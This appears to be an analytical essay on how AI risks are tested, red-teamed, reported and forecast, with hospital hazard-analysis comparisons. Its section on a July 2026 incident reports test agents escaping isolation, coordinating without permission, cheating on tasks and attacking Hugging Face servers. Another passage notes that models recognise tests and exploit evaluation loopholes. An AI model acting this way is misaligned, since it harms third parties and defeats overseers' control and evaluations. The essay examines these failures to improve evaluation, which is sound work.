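The biology benchmarks are a stand-in that misses part of the harm, as their difference from the laboratory shows. A stand-in can also include things that aren't harmful. Weidinger and colleagues describe a test that measured stereotypes in language models by how closely the models associated pairs of words. Some of the pairs were innocuous, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon", so a model could look more prejudiced because it had learned a harmless association. They recommend measuring the same harm in several ways, since disagreement between the results is a sign that the measures have captured different things.

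Faulty tasks can make a test misleading even when it is a good stand-in for what it is meant to measure. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well models can exploit weaknesses in software, had never been solved by any of the company's models before July 2026. OpenAI says that some tasks may have no known solution, but nobody has established how many are impossible. If all 198 were, a model that solved every other task would score 78 per cent, and a reader who took this to mean that it fails about one time in five would underestimate it. Leaked answers cause the opposite error, because a model that saw them in its training data can score highly without being able to do the work. Schwartz and colleagues describe this problem for benchmarks in general.

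Tasks also become too easy as models improve. If last year's chatbot passed 396 of the 400 messages about fear and this year's passes 398, the engineers can hardly tell which is safer. Similarly, once a model outperforms the experts on the biology benchmarks, comparing it with them gives little information about the danger of further improvement. The tasks in the laboratory trial were too hard, which also hid differences, because few people in either group finished.

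Finally, the model may recognise the test. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that models had begun more often to distinguish test settings from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A companion chatbot might recognise the engineers' messages because the engineers corrected their typing mistakes and frightened users don't. If it then behaved more carefully, it could pass a million trials, and the rule of three would give a very low upper limit on the failure rate, but only for tests. Testers need tasks that are harder to tell from real use, or evidence from real use itself, rather than more trials.

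### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026 a capability test at OpenAI caused real damage. The company was measuring how well several models could carry out complex cyberattacks, and OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement that it had deliberately left off the safeguards in customers' versions. It ran the models as agents, programs that pursue a task through many steps on their own, and meant to isolate them from the internet. The agents got around that barrier and communicated with each other without permission. Many then attacked Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass the test.

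In an independent review, the AI safety research groups METR and Redwood Research counted 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board, about 700 of which took part in the attack, according to TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI connected it with its own tests four days later.

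The test scores would have given OpenAI little warning. According to OpenAI, most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer to their task by cheating. They continued because some had read the benchmark's published description, which said that a scorer would also check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's own scorer did not check this, so the agents gained nothing from the attack. Because cheating could count as a success, finding the problem required examining what the agents did.

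Staff at OpenAI had found this risk weeks before the attack, but the people who could have stopped the test did not recognise it. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the message board and other agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, Axios reports. After an outage in early July, the security team repaired the weaknesses it knew about and testing resumed. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not understand the significance of the agents' communication.

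Ben Bernstein, a manager at the security company Huntress, told reporters that researchers had essentially triggered the incident by assigning roughly 200 impossible tasks. OpenAI's figures give him some support, since 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident were among the 198 that its models had never solved. However, OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for getting around restrictions, and that agents adopted goals from one another. Removing the unsolved tasks might have prevented this attack, but the agents would still have had those habits.

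OpenAI argued in its first statement that the incident implies that capabilities seen in tests carry over to real settings. That is a fair conclusion, but the incident is weak evidence about how often this would happen in ordinary use. The safeguards were reduced, the tasks were extremely hard, and the agents that drove the attack used unusually large amounts of computation. The model mainly responsible was a research version that OpenAI never intended to release. But the problem isn't confined to OpenAI, as Axios notes that Anthropic and Meta have both since said their models hacked real systems during testing before release.

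OpenAI has responded with more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and closer monitoring of the agents' reasoning. Companies could also analyse a dangerous test for hazards before running it. In an STPA of the OpenAI test, the staff on call would be a controller, the monitoring alerts their feedback, and "stop the test" one of their control actions. The first question in the table would be what happens if they receive an alert and don't give that command.

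## Who takes part in testing and reporting and what they find

In the July 2026 test, OpenAI chose the tasks, ran the agents and interpreted the alerts. Outside researchers examined the agents' behaviour only after the attack. Outsiders can take part earlier by helping to choose what to test, producing the test cases, or judging whether an output is harmful. A company can involve them in just one of these steps.

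Producing test cases is probably the easiest part of testing to open to the public, but it doesn't change the company's list of risks. Suppose the companion chatbot company lists three risks (insults, false medical advice and sexual content) and invites 500 members of the public to provoke them, with a point for each success. A widow in the group notices that the chatbot prolongs the conversation whenever she mentions visiting her sister. She earns no points for this and the form has no place to report it, so she goes back to asking about heart pills, and the company ends the day with 2,000 examples but no new risks on its list.

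For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people about red teaming in China. One of them, an outside expert, had a similar experience when he was invited to test a chatbot that the government had developed. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. He could write whatever prompts he liked, but a harmful answer that used none of the terms would not have counted.

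Outsiders can change the list only if they are involved before the scoring rules are set. Schwartz and colleagues propose that stakeholders help evaluators define the problem and the goals of an evaluation. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, propose involving the red team even earlier, when a product is only an idea, to ask whether the problem needs AI at all.

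Who judges a chatbot's replies matters because people can read the same reply differently. If a chatbot tells a widow "You don't need her, you have me", an engineer may mark the reply as affectionate and the widow's sister may mark it as harmful. If only engineers mark the replies, the company may not learn that other people disagree.

### Three public exercises

In late 2024, Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that works on AI evaluation, ran three large exercises with government partners. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) describe all three in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*. Several of them work for the organisers, so they are partly assessing their own projects.

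The first exercise was part of a pilot of Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol online, and 457 people did. They competed to get as many rule-breaking outputs as possible from three language models. The tasks were to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, make a travel adviser state false facts or plan nonsensical trips, and make a film and television guide reveal spoilers.

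NIST's staff had chosen to test for effects that could arise in many sectors, such as misinformation and flawed reasoning, according to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*. Under NIST's published plan, professional assessors would annotate the outputs. Testers also filled in questionnaires, according to NIST's pilot report by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, so the people who produced the test cases had some say in judging the applications.

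For the second exercise, at a US cybersecurity conference in October 2024, the organisers picked red teamers from the 30 highest scorers in the first. They worked in two teams to attack office software from four developers who had applied to take part. They tried to provoke failures in six categories from a NIST list of generative AI risks, and then assessed how useful the list was for red teaming. This assessment came closer to letting participants choose the risks, because they could criticise the list, though only after they had worked from it. But selecting people by score favours those who are best at producing the failures that the organisers already had in mind, and it would have excluded the widow in the invented example.

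The third exercise took place in Asia, under Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025), most AI testing addresses universal risks and neglects non-Western contexts, so developers don't know how those risks appear in a particular culture. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) reports that more than 350 people in nine countries tested four language models for stereotypes in English and regional languages. Not all of them were ordinary users, as the six who travelled from Japan came from universities, research institutes, an industry association and the country's AI Safety Institute (University of Tokyo, 2024).

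In the first challenge, the models gave racially and culturally offensive answers in English and eight Asian languages, according to a news report in Magzter. In the second, more than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries tested whether applications leaked data, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). Safeguards that seemed strong in English could fail when testers changed language or script or used regional slang, IMDA staff said in GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*.

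These results show that outsiders can add to testing even when someone else has written the list of risks. Leaked data and stereotypes are familiar risks, but a developer whose testers all work in English could remove them in English and wrongly assume they were gone in other languages too.

It is unclear whether any of the three exercises found something that expert testers had missed. Kennedy and colleagues argue that the approach produces meaningful results and that most countries developing AI could copy it, but they report neither the number of failures nor a comparison with professionals. An organiser could make that comparison by giving a professional team the same models, tasks and hours, then counting the failures that only one of the two groups found.

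### Red teamers who are targets of a stereotype

In the Korean study *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026), people with direct experience of the harm both produced test cases and did the judging. The participants were 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul. Many Koreans look down on these universities and call them *jibangdae*, a derogatory word for a regional university. This prejudice can affect hiring, friendship and marriage, and people can easily defend it as a judgement of merit.

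The researchers chose 20 participants from 117 people who expressed interest, after excluding seven who showed possible signs of trauma. The participants had a short lesson on AI bias and red teaming, then spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot of their choice, usually ChatGPT, produce stereotypes about people like themselves. They could use prompt templates written for unrelated subjects. The participants rated the replies themselves and counted 52 of 82 attempts as successes, 16 as failures and 14 as too ambiguous to judge.

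Their best material came from their own lives. One tutor had heard that parents in some districts wanted only graduates of prestigious universities. He asked ChatGPT to play such a parent, who interviews a *jibangdae* tutor and then talks about him to a friend on the phone. The chatbot added, unprompted, that the tutor looked shabby and would shrink in front of her child. An engineer in another country probably wouldn't think of testing that scenario.

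Participants also objected to replies that an outsider might consider acceptable. The researchers counted 27 instances in which a chatbot described real inequalities between universities but presented them as a fact of life, and participants consistently judged such replies harmful. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which members of a stereotyped group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did. Companies still have to decide whose ratings to use. Participants themselves found this difficult, and many marked a statistical argument as safe even though it upset them.

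Kim and colleagues measured six psychological outcomes in participants before and after the task. Distress and negative emotion both rose by about one standard deviation of the individual changes, which counts as a large effect. Participants also became more conscious of stigma. Their regard for their group fell, but that result only just reached significance (p = 0.049). If there were no real change in six independent measures, the chance of at least one result that strong would still be about 26 per cent. Participants' self-esteem as individuals and their positive emotions did not change significantly.

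Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. Several took the chatbot's words as public opinion. "When the AI speaks, it feels like the whole world is speaking to me," one said. A man whose attacks all failed still felt ashamed of having tried so hard to make the chatbot call him inferior. Yet 14 participants thought 45 minutes was too short, and most were willing to take part again. Many were proud of the work and believed it would protect others.

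The study gives good reason to think that lived experience helps people write realistic attacks. But because no outsiders did the same task, it can't show that these participants found more than outsiders would have, or how much of their distress came from attacking their own identity rather than from reading hostile text for 45 minutes. The researchers also didn't follow participants for long enough to learn whether the effects lasted. The screening was right, but it also removed people whom the prejudice may have hurt most, so their knowledge is missing from the results.

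### Everyday users as auditors

People can also find faults simply by using a product often. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which ordinary users found failures that experts had overlooked, especially failures that arise only in particular circumstances. In one field study lasting several weeks, users of a tool called WeAudit found subtle faults in image generators, and practitioners considered their reports good enough to act on. In 2021, Twitter invited the public to look for bias in the program that cropped users' pictures.

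Park and colleagues then tested how to divide such work between people and AI. They asked 71 students, most of whom had never done red teaming, to find failures in a shopping chatbot. Each student worked for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with three AI assistants, in varying order. One assistant suggested attacks, another flagged possible failures, and the third drafted the report.

| | Without AI | With AI |
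|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the chatbot | 248 | 310 |
| Messages counted as successful attacks | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average attack strategies per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Average failure types per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

With AI help, the students found more failures but hardly any new kinds. As a group, they had already found all eight failure types on the researchers' list without help, and the small rise in types per student was not significant after correction for multiple tests. The researchers sorted every finding into those eight types, so a ninth would have been hard to see in the results.

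The assistants also influenced what the students counted as a failure. The second assistant flagged 275 of the 310 exchanges, and in 264 of these the student entered the same failure type. Yet the students counted only 51 attacks as successes, so in at least 213 exchanges they entered the assistant's category without deciding that the attack had worked. Many may have left the label in place. They also submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports unchanged. Since the students decided what counted as a success, part of the rise from 4.4 to 16.5 per cent may reflect more lenient judgement rather than better attacks. Park and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that experts judge the conversations without knowing which involved AI.

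On this evidence, AI does less damage when it suggests attacks than when it suggests verdicts. Some students said the suggested attacks gave them ideas they would not have had, though others began to imitate the suggestions. A suggested verdict saves more effort, but it can replace the judgement the company recruited people to provide.

In all five exercises, the organisers had chosen the subject before participants arrived.

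| Exercise | Who chose the risks | Who produced the test cases | Who judged the outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA pilot | NIST | US residents | Professional assessors, with questionnaires for testers |
| US conference | Organisers, from a NIST list that testers then reviewed | High scorers from the first exercise | Not stated |
| Singapore, 2024 | Organisers | Participants from nine countries | Annotators |
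| Korean study | Researchers | People the stereotype targets | The same people |
| Shopping chatbot | Researchers | Students, half the time with AI | The same students, half the time with AI |

The entry for Singapore's judges is based on IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report*, which includes separate instructions for red teamers and annotators.

### What organisations do with the findings

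A finding changes a product only if someone with authority acts on it. In Ren and colleagues' interviews, organisations often brought in the red team after building the software, sometimes just before release, when a serious fault was expensive to repair. One tester said that by the fifth day his boss was hinting that the "blue team", which defends the system, should win.

Another tester worked on weather-prediction software. When his team made it produce false reports of disasters, managers first thought the reports might be entertaining enough to promote the product. Then the team showed that they could break into the underlying system and that the defenders could not fix the weakness. The managers were furious and ordered the testers to stop.

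Ren and colleagues also found that few red teams used research on users. Interviewees gave vague answers when asked whom the testing was meant to protect. An engineer at an online shop said her company aimed to be the second-least compliant in AI safety, since regulators would be unlikely to single it out. But one team that tested a therapy chatbot offered distressed users an in-person conversation and arranged for a counsellor to follow up.

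These accounts show several ways a company can run a red-team exercise and learn little from it. They come from 17 people, found partly through one another's contacts, and more than half had done the work for less than a year, so they can't show how common such interference is, in China or elsewhere.

Even a willing company needs more than a list of failures. Park and colleagues showed the students' findings to four people who evaluate AI for online retailers. The evaluators wanted to know who had taken part, what the group had tested without finding a fault, and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a repair. They also differed in how they ranked the findings. One put severity before frequency, while another said her team would escalate privacy and fairness problems however rare they were. An outsider who reports a rare fault may therefore get a response from one company but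 not another.

Kennedy and colleagues say the Singapore exercise supplied data for new benchmarks, which the government is pursuing. Developers can use a benchmark to repeat the test without asking hundreds of people to elicit the same insulting outputs again.

### Reporting after release

After release, anyone can report a harm without an invitation, so in principle users can take part at all three points, by deciding what matters, supplying the example and calling it harmful. In practice, they still have to notice a harm and connect it with the product, so slow harms such as dependence are as easy to miss here as in the incident databases.

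Some people stop using an AI system without reporting the problem they had with it. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees described a survey in which older people who had received false information from an AI system were unlikely to trust it again. Someone who has deleted an app has little reason to look for its complaints form, and people who never used the product, like the elderly woman in the earlier Futures Wheel example, may not know the form exists. Staff often see problems first, but Ren and colleagues cite research showing that raising an ethical concern can put employees at personal risk, particularly those from marginalised groups.

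Making harm easier to report removes some of these obstacles but not others. As a hypothetical example, suppose insults and growing dependence each harm 1,000 of the companion company's users, and 600 of those harmed by insults recognise the harm but only 40 of those harmed by dependence do. If 1 per cent of the users who recognise a harm fill in a long web form, the company can expect six reports of insults and probably none of dependence. If the company adds a reporting button to every conversation and 10 per cent of these users press it, the company can expect 60 reports of insults and four of dependence.

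The ratio is still 15 to one, so the reports misrepresent how common the two harms are as much as before. But the chance of receiving at least one report of dependence has risen from 33 to 99 per cent. That is a large gain for identifying risks, provided that somebody reads the four reports and doesn't dismiss them because they are so few compared with the 60 reports of the other harm.

Making reports easier to write has less certain benefits. Park and colleagues note that auditors sometimes leave out valid findings because writing them up is tedious. In their experiment, AI drafts more than tripled the length of a typical report, but the students changed so few drafts that the assistant wrote most of the added text. One student said she felt closer to the reports she had written herself and had spent little time thinking about the others. A company that offers a similar tool should keep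 users' original words, since "he went quiet after the update" may contain more information than three polished sentences about a safety failure.

### Duplicates, noise, pay and participation for show

In open testing, hundreds of people who attack the same system will often find the same fault. Software can group the duplicates, and repetition has some value because it shows how easy a failure is to cause deliberately. An organiser who wants more variety would do better to recruit people with different experiences than to recruit more people, as the group formula given earlier implies.

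Noise is harder to deal with, because outsiders report disappointments, misunderstandings and jokes as well as harms. The AI Incident Database has had to create a separate category for warnings that were not incidents. Professional assessors can filter the reports, as in NIST's pilot, but they may discard the unfamiliar harms that outsiders were supposed to contribute. The dashboard that Park and colleagues built partly addresses this by keeping both judgements when the human auditor and the AI detector disagree, so a reviewer can look at the conversation and decide. A company could also keep both judgements when affected users and its own staff disagree.

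Testing can also be unpleasant work. Kim and colleagues paid $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, guaranteed full payment to anyone who stopped early, and had staff trained in counselling watch for distress. They argue that pay should reflect emotional strain and personal knowledge as well as time. Ren and colleagues' interviewees described much worse conditions. One red team consisted of four part-time interns, most companies offered no psychological support, and one woman described how managers gradually moved the checking of AI-generated pornography from men to women. Better pay and support would address the complaint about exploitation but would not remove the distress. That is a reason to ask targeted people only the questions that they alone can answer, and to use software to repeat the attacks they have already found.

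The most damaging criticism is that companies invite the public for show. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming performative when nobody tracks the findings, ranks them, fixes the problems and checks that the fixes work. They don't expect a company to fix everything, and it may have good reasons to reject a complaint. A company can make the exercise harder to fake by letting participants add risks to the list before testing starts and telling them afterwards what it changed, what it declined to change and why. The widow could then at least find out whether anyone had looked into what the chatbot says when she mentions her sister.

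## How well foreseen risks match recorded harms

Suppose the companion company keeps the list of risks its staff wrote before launch and compares it two years later with the harms users have reported. The company can look for an entry describing each reported harm, which shows what share of those harms the staff missed. This check is easy to confuse with comparing how much space the list and the reports give to each subject. A list with one entry on fraud and nineteen on bias has named fraud, even if half of the users' reports are about it.

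### Developers, researchers and 869 incidents

The largest comparison for AI measures how much space different sources give to each type of risk. Rao and colleagues, whose count of model cards appeared earlier, compared developers' warnings with 967 risks in the MIT AI Risk Repository and the 869 incidents that the AI Incident Database held in January 2025. The repository drew its risks from 43 published frameworks, most of them by researchers. The language model GPT-4o sorted the warnings and incidents into seven categories, while people had already labeled the repository's risks.

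| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' list | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44.5% | 17.6% | 27.5% |
| System failures and limitations | 37.3% | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| Misinformation | 10.2% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| Malicious use | 4.0% | 16.6% | 22.4% |
| Privacy and security | 2.9% | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
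| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.6% |

Developers wrote mainly about faults they can observe while building a model. The first two categories make up 82 per cent of their warnings and 51 per cent of the incidents. Researchers gave socioeconomic and environmental harm five times the share it has in the incident records. Rao and colleagues think this emphasis is forward-looking, because such harms develop slowly, are hard to trace and rarely make the news.

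That is plausible, since many slow harms never reach a database. But the gap would look the same if researchers worried too much about jobs and inequality, and we can't tell from the percentages which explanation is right. For example, the researchers' list has 33 entries on environmental harm, but GPT-4o classified no incidents under that heading. A data centre's electricity use rarely produces an event with a date and a victim, so the lack of incidents is weak evidence for either explanation.

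### Do experts overlook misuse?

Rao and colleagues call malicious use and misinformation blind spots, concluding that developers and researchers both tend to overlook them. Malicious use makes up 22 per cent of incidents, but only 4 per cent of developers' warnings and 17 per cent of the researchers' list. The researchers' shortfall is due entirely to fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which make up 14.7 per cent of incidents but only 4.6 per cent of their list. Without these, malicious use is about 12 per cent of the researchers' list and 8 per cent of incidents, so researchers gave cyberattacks, disinformation and other misuse a larger share than they have in the incidents.

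"Overlook" is also misleading because both the developers and the researchers had named the risk. The model cards mention fraud 912 times, counting copies, and the researchers' list has 44 entries on it. GPT-4o sorted the incidents into 18 narrower types of harm, and both groups had named all 18, so they missed nothing if naming the type is enough.

That perfect score is no more reliable than the claim of a blind spot. The MIT project developed its categories from researchers' frameworks, and GPT-4o's instructions required it to put every incident into exactly one of them, so even a harm that no researcher had imagined would have ended up in the nearest category. In one incident classified under system failures, a warehouse robot burst a can of bear spray and injured workers. A researcher who had written "robots may behave unreliably" would get credit for foreseeing it.

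The shares also have faults. They must add up to 100 per cent, so a developer who copies a warning about bias into a new card lowers the share for misuse without having thought any less about misuse. A deepfake used to cheat someone out of money involves both misinformation and fraud, but it counts under only one heading. Using different labellers may also affect the shares. When Rao and colleagues checked GPT-4o against the human labels on the researchers' list, the two agreed 83 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o put 32 risks under malicious use that people had filed elsewhere. Those risks make up 3 per cent of the list, while the gap between researchers and incidents is 6 percentage points. GPT-4o probably made some errors in the other direction too, so the net effect is unclear. Rao and colleagues reply that many of the mismatches were not errors, because the categories overlap. This is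 fair, but the overlap also makes the exact shares partly arbitrary.

The study also doesn't test foresight, because many of the incidents happened before the experts wrote their lists. For example, the researchers' entry on realistic images of people who don't exist describes a recorded harm when it says that such identities "are already being used in malicious activities".

The study does support the narrower criticism that developers' warnings about misuse are often too vague to help. The warning on one video-generation model's card is that it "outputs realistic faces". In one recorded incident, criminals used deepfake videos to cheat immigrants in Canada out of thousands of dollars. Nobody could have worked out from the card whom to warn or what to warn them about. Rao and colleagues propose that every risk description at least state the situation in which harm might occur.

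### What hospital teams foresaw

Hospitals have compared foreseen failures with recorded ones, one by one. This is easier for them because both lists can cover the same staff and procedure. They often use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), in which a team maps the steps of a procedure, lists the ways each step could fail, and scores each failure for severity, probability and how easily someone would notice it.

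In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) checked the work of two such teams in English hospitals. The teams had analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Staff had reported 22 relevant incidents over three years, and the teams had named the type of failure in 13 (59 per cent). Seven of the other nine incidents were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure. In the remaining two, the prescription specified the wrong route into the body.

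All 22 reports dated from before or around the time the teams met, so the teams had overlooked failures that had already occurred in their own hospitals. But the nine missed incidents involve only two types of failure, and one more line in the analysis would have covered seven of the nine. A score that counts incidents can therefore look much worse than one that counts types of failure.

The teams' estimates of likelihood were also higher than those in the records. They expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. Underreporting may explain the difference. Shebl and colleagues cite a study in which voluntary reports picked up only 1 per cent of prescribing errors. If that rate applied here, one report a year would mean about 100 errors a year, and an estimate of once a month would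 be too low.

Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021), in *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, did a similar check at a British cancer centre. A team of seven listed 36 ways in which radiotherapy for lung cancer could go wrong. Staff had reported 38 incidents in two years, and the list covered 25 of them. Nine of the other 13 were delays or problems with appointment times. In two more, staff failed to take a scheduled image, and in another nobody told a patient that the aim of the treatment had changed. The last was a software fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable.

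Gilmore and Rowbottom attribute the misses to the team talking mostly about wrong actions and seldom about omitted ones. The scoring may have made this worse, since a delay often has no measurable consequence, even if it upsets the patient. The missed incidents were also mild on average, and none of the 38 incidents harmed anyone. Gilmore and Rowbottom cite an earlier radiotherapy study with a similar result, in which the analysis missed 13 of 33 incidents.

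Some of the matches were loose. Gilmore and Rowbottom acknowledge that one entry, that a planner produces a treatment plan the machine can't deliver, covers many different mistakes. Five entries accounted for 18 of the 25 matches. A shorter list of broader entries might have matched even more incidents but been less useful to the staff in deciding what to prevent.

### Two methods in one clinic

Two methods that each list every important risk should produce nearly the same list. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) tested this in a London service for patients who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Five staff spent six hours on a version of FMEA designed for healthcare. Five others with matching jobs spent two hours on a quicker technique, in which a facilitator asks "what if?" about each step.

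The longer workshop produced 72 risks and the shorter one 61. Only 17 of the 61 had a full match on the other list, and another 11 matched in part. None of the 12 risks that the longer workshop rated most serious had a full match. Different people attended each workshop, and one group had three times as much time, so the study can't show how much of the difference came from the methods. It does show that a clinic running either workshop alone would have missed many risks that its own staff could name.

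Both lists overlapped even less with what the service had learned from investigations of past incidents, staff interviews and board meetings. Those sources identified communication with family doctors and other services as a serious danger. The workshop groups barely mentioned it, because both used a diagram that covered only tasks inside the clinic. In the longer workshop, someone asked whether patients understood their treatment, but the group set the question aside because it didn't fit the procedure, and it never reached the final list. Neither group mentioned needle safety, although the clinic takes blood.

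### What carries over to AI

AI developers could make similar omissions. A team that asks what a companion chatbot might wrongly say can easily forget to ask what it might fail to say, such as a question to a frightened user. If the team must score each risk for severity, it may drop loneliness for the same reason the radiotherapy team dropped delays. A diagram that covers only the company will leave out the user's doctor and sister, as the clinic's diagram left out other services.

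The percentages apply much less well to the companion company. The hospital teams named the type of 59 to 66 per cent of the incidents, and the rate in industry can be similar. Caseley, Guerra and Froome cite experiments in *Measuring Hazard Identification* in which HAZOP, the guide-word method described earlier, found 71 per cent of the hazards in accident reports. But the hospital staff were analysing a familiar procedure they carried out themselves. The companion company's users are strangers who may use the chatbot for something the company never planned, and some of them are criminals. The hospital studies contain nothing like fraud, so they can't show how well a team foresees deliberate misuse.

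An analysis also goes out of date. Shebl and colleagues warn that a hospital's results last only until guidelines, technology or staff change. A chatbot company may replace its model several times a year, and each new model can make old entries irrelevant and add risks that nobody has considered. For these reasons AI teams might well do worse than the hospital teams, though they can also draw on far more published warnings than a single ward can, and no study has settled which group does better.

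### Estimating what neither list contains

Comparing a team's list of risks with records of harm can reveal reported harms that the team missed, but not risks absent from both. Taylor (1981), in *Completeness and discrimination of hazard analyses*, argued that an analyst should know which types of hazard remain uninvestigated. One technique can roughly estimate how many have been missed, but it can't identify them.

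The technique, capture–recapture, comes from biology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If a fifth of the second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about a fifth of the fish in the lake. For risks, one list serves as the first catch and another as the second:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of risks on the two lists, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. Suppose the companion company has foreseen 40 risks, the records contain 30, and 15 are on both lists. Half of the recorded risks had been foreseen. If the foreseen list contains half of *all* the risks too, there are 80:

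N = 40 × 30 / 15 = 80

The two lists together name 40 + 30 − 15 = 55 different risks, so an estimated 25 remain unnamed. The foreseen list would then cover 40 of 80 risks, or 50 per cent. The 25 unnamed risks belong to Kaplan and Garrick's category for scenarios not otherwise listed, but the estimate does not measure how likely or serious they are.

Caseley and colleagues used the formula on two contractors competing to supply the same equipment to the British Ministry of Defence. Halfway through the first phase of design work, the contractors had listed 45 and 33 hazards, with only 22 in common, which gives an estimate of 67.5 hazards in total. By the end of the phase, they listed 40 and 41, with 35 in common. The estimate was then about 47, of which the two had found 46. It may have fallen because the lists were more mature, or because a different auditor matched the later ones. Matching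 takes judgement. For example, one contractor wrote "human error" where the other listed stressful conditions, inadequate training and poor manuals.

The warfarin study's result depends even more on how matches are counted. Potts and colleagues counted each partial match as half a match and estimated a total of 190 risks, of which the workshops had named about 110. Counting partial matches in full lowers the estimated total to about 150, and leaving them out raises it to about 260.

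### How the estimate goes wrong

The formula works only if a risk's presence on one list makes it no more or less likely to be on the other. Obvious risks break this rule because nearly everyone finds them. Suppose there are 100 risks, and each list includes 90 per cent of the 20 obvious ones but only 10 per cent of the 80 obscure ones. Each list then has 26 entries, and about 17 are on both, so the formula gives a total of about 40. Since the two lists contain about 35 different risks, the company would think that about five remained unnamed, when the true number is about 65.

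Reading the incident records before listing risks has a similar effect. In the original example, suppose the company's staff had done this and added ten recorded risks they would not have thought of themselves. The foreseen list would grow to 50 and the overlap to 25, so the estimated total would fall to 60. The two lists together would still name the same 55 risks, but the estimated number of unnamed risks would fall from 25 to 5. Most people who write lists of AI risks follow the news, so their lists are probably far from independent of the records.

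Prevention, by contrast, raises the estimate. If the company foresaw five further risks and fixed them before anyone was hurt, they are on its list but not in the records. Had it done nothing, the records would contain 35 risks, with 20 in common, and the estimate would be 70 instead of 80. Prevention also makes the company's foresight look worse, because the share of recorded harms it had foreseen falls from 57 to 50 per cent. Imaginary risks raise the estimate too, because they lengthen the foreseen list and can never match a record.

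The formula has a more basic problem with risks that cannot yet appear in records. Suppose ten of the 40 foreseen risks concern a robot body for the chatbot that nobody has built. Even thorough reporting could not produce a record that matches them. If the company leaves them out, it has 30 foreseen risks, 30 recorded and 15 in common, so the formula estimates 60 risks that could already have occurred. The original answer of 80 would be right only if there were 20 robot risks in all, and the company has no evidence about that. If there were 100, the total would be about 160, twice the original estimate.

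Broad categories can make the formula useless. In Rao and colleagues' comparison, the researchers' list covers 23 types of risk, and the incidents fall under 18 of them. The formula therefore gives a total of 23 × 18 / 18 = 23 types, which leaves none to find. This result follows from how the researchers sorted the incidents, so it should not reassure developers.

Because lists of AI risks are so dependent on one another, capture–recapture is more useful for warning that risks are missing than for estimating how many. A small overlap between two careful teams' lists is good evidence that many risks are missing, but a large overlap may only mean that both teams found the easy ones.

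### Grading *AI 2027*

The comparisons so far are retrospective. A dated forecast allows a stricter test because it is fixed before the events happen. AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, contains numerical and qualitative predictions for that year. The group graded these predictions itself in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026).

Its main result was that progress ran at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed across measures such as test scores, revenue and computing power. In the scenario, the best model scored 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, while the actual best score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the forecast of $18 billion. The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The mean pace across individual predictions is 75 per cent and the median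 is 84 per cent, but AI Futures Project preferred to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power.

None of this measures accuracy about *risks*. The scenario made a few claims about those for 2025, and they are harder to mark.

- It predicted that a leading model would be a good hacker. AI Futures Project judged that models were very strong at helping people to hack, but that it was unclear how good they were on their own. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a few months later, which is strong evidence on that question, at least for models with reduced safeguards.
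- It predicted that the model could give substantial help to terrorists designing biological weapons. AI Futures Project counts this as on track because OpenAI and Anthropic raised their own danger ratings. Those ratings partly reflect caution, and the laboratory trial with novices found no clear benefit.
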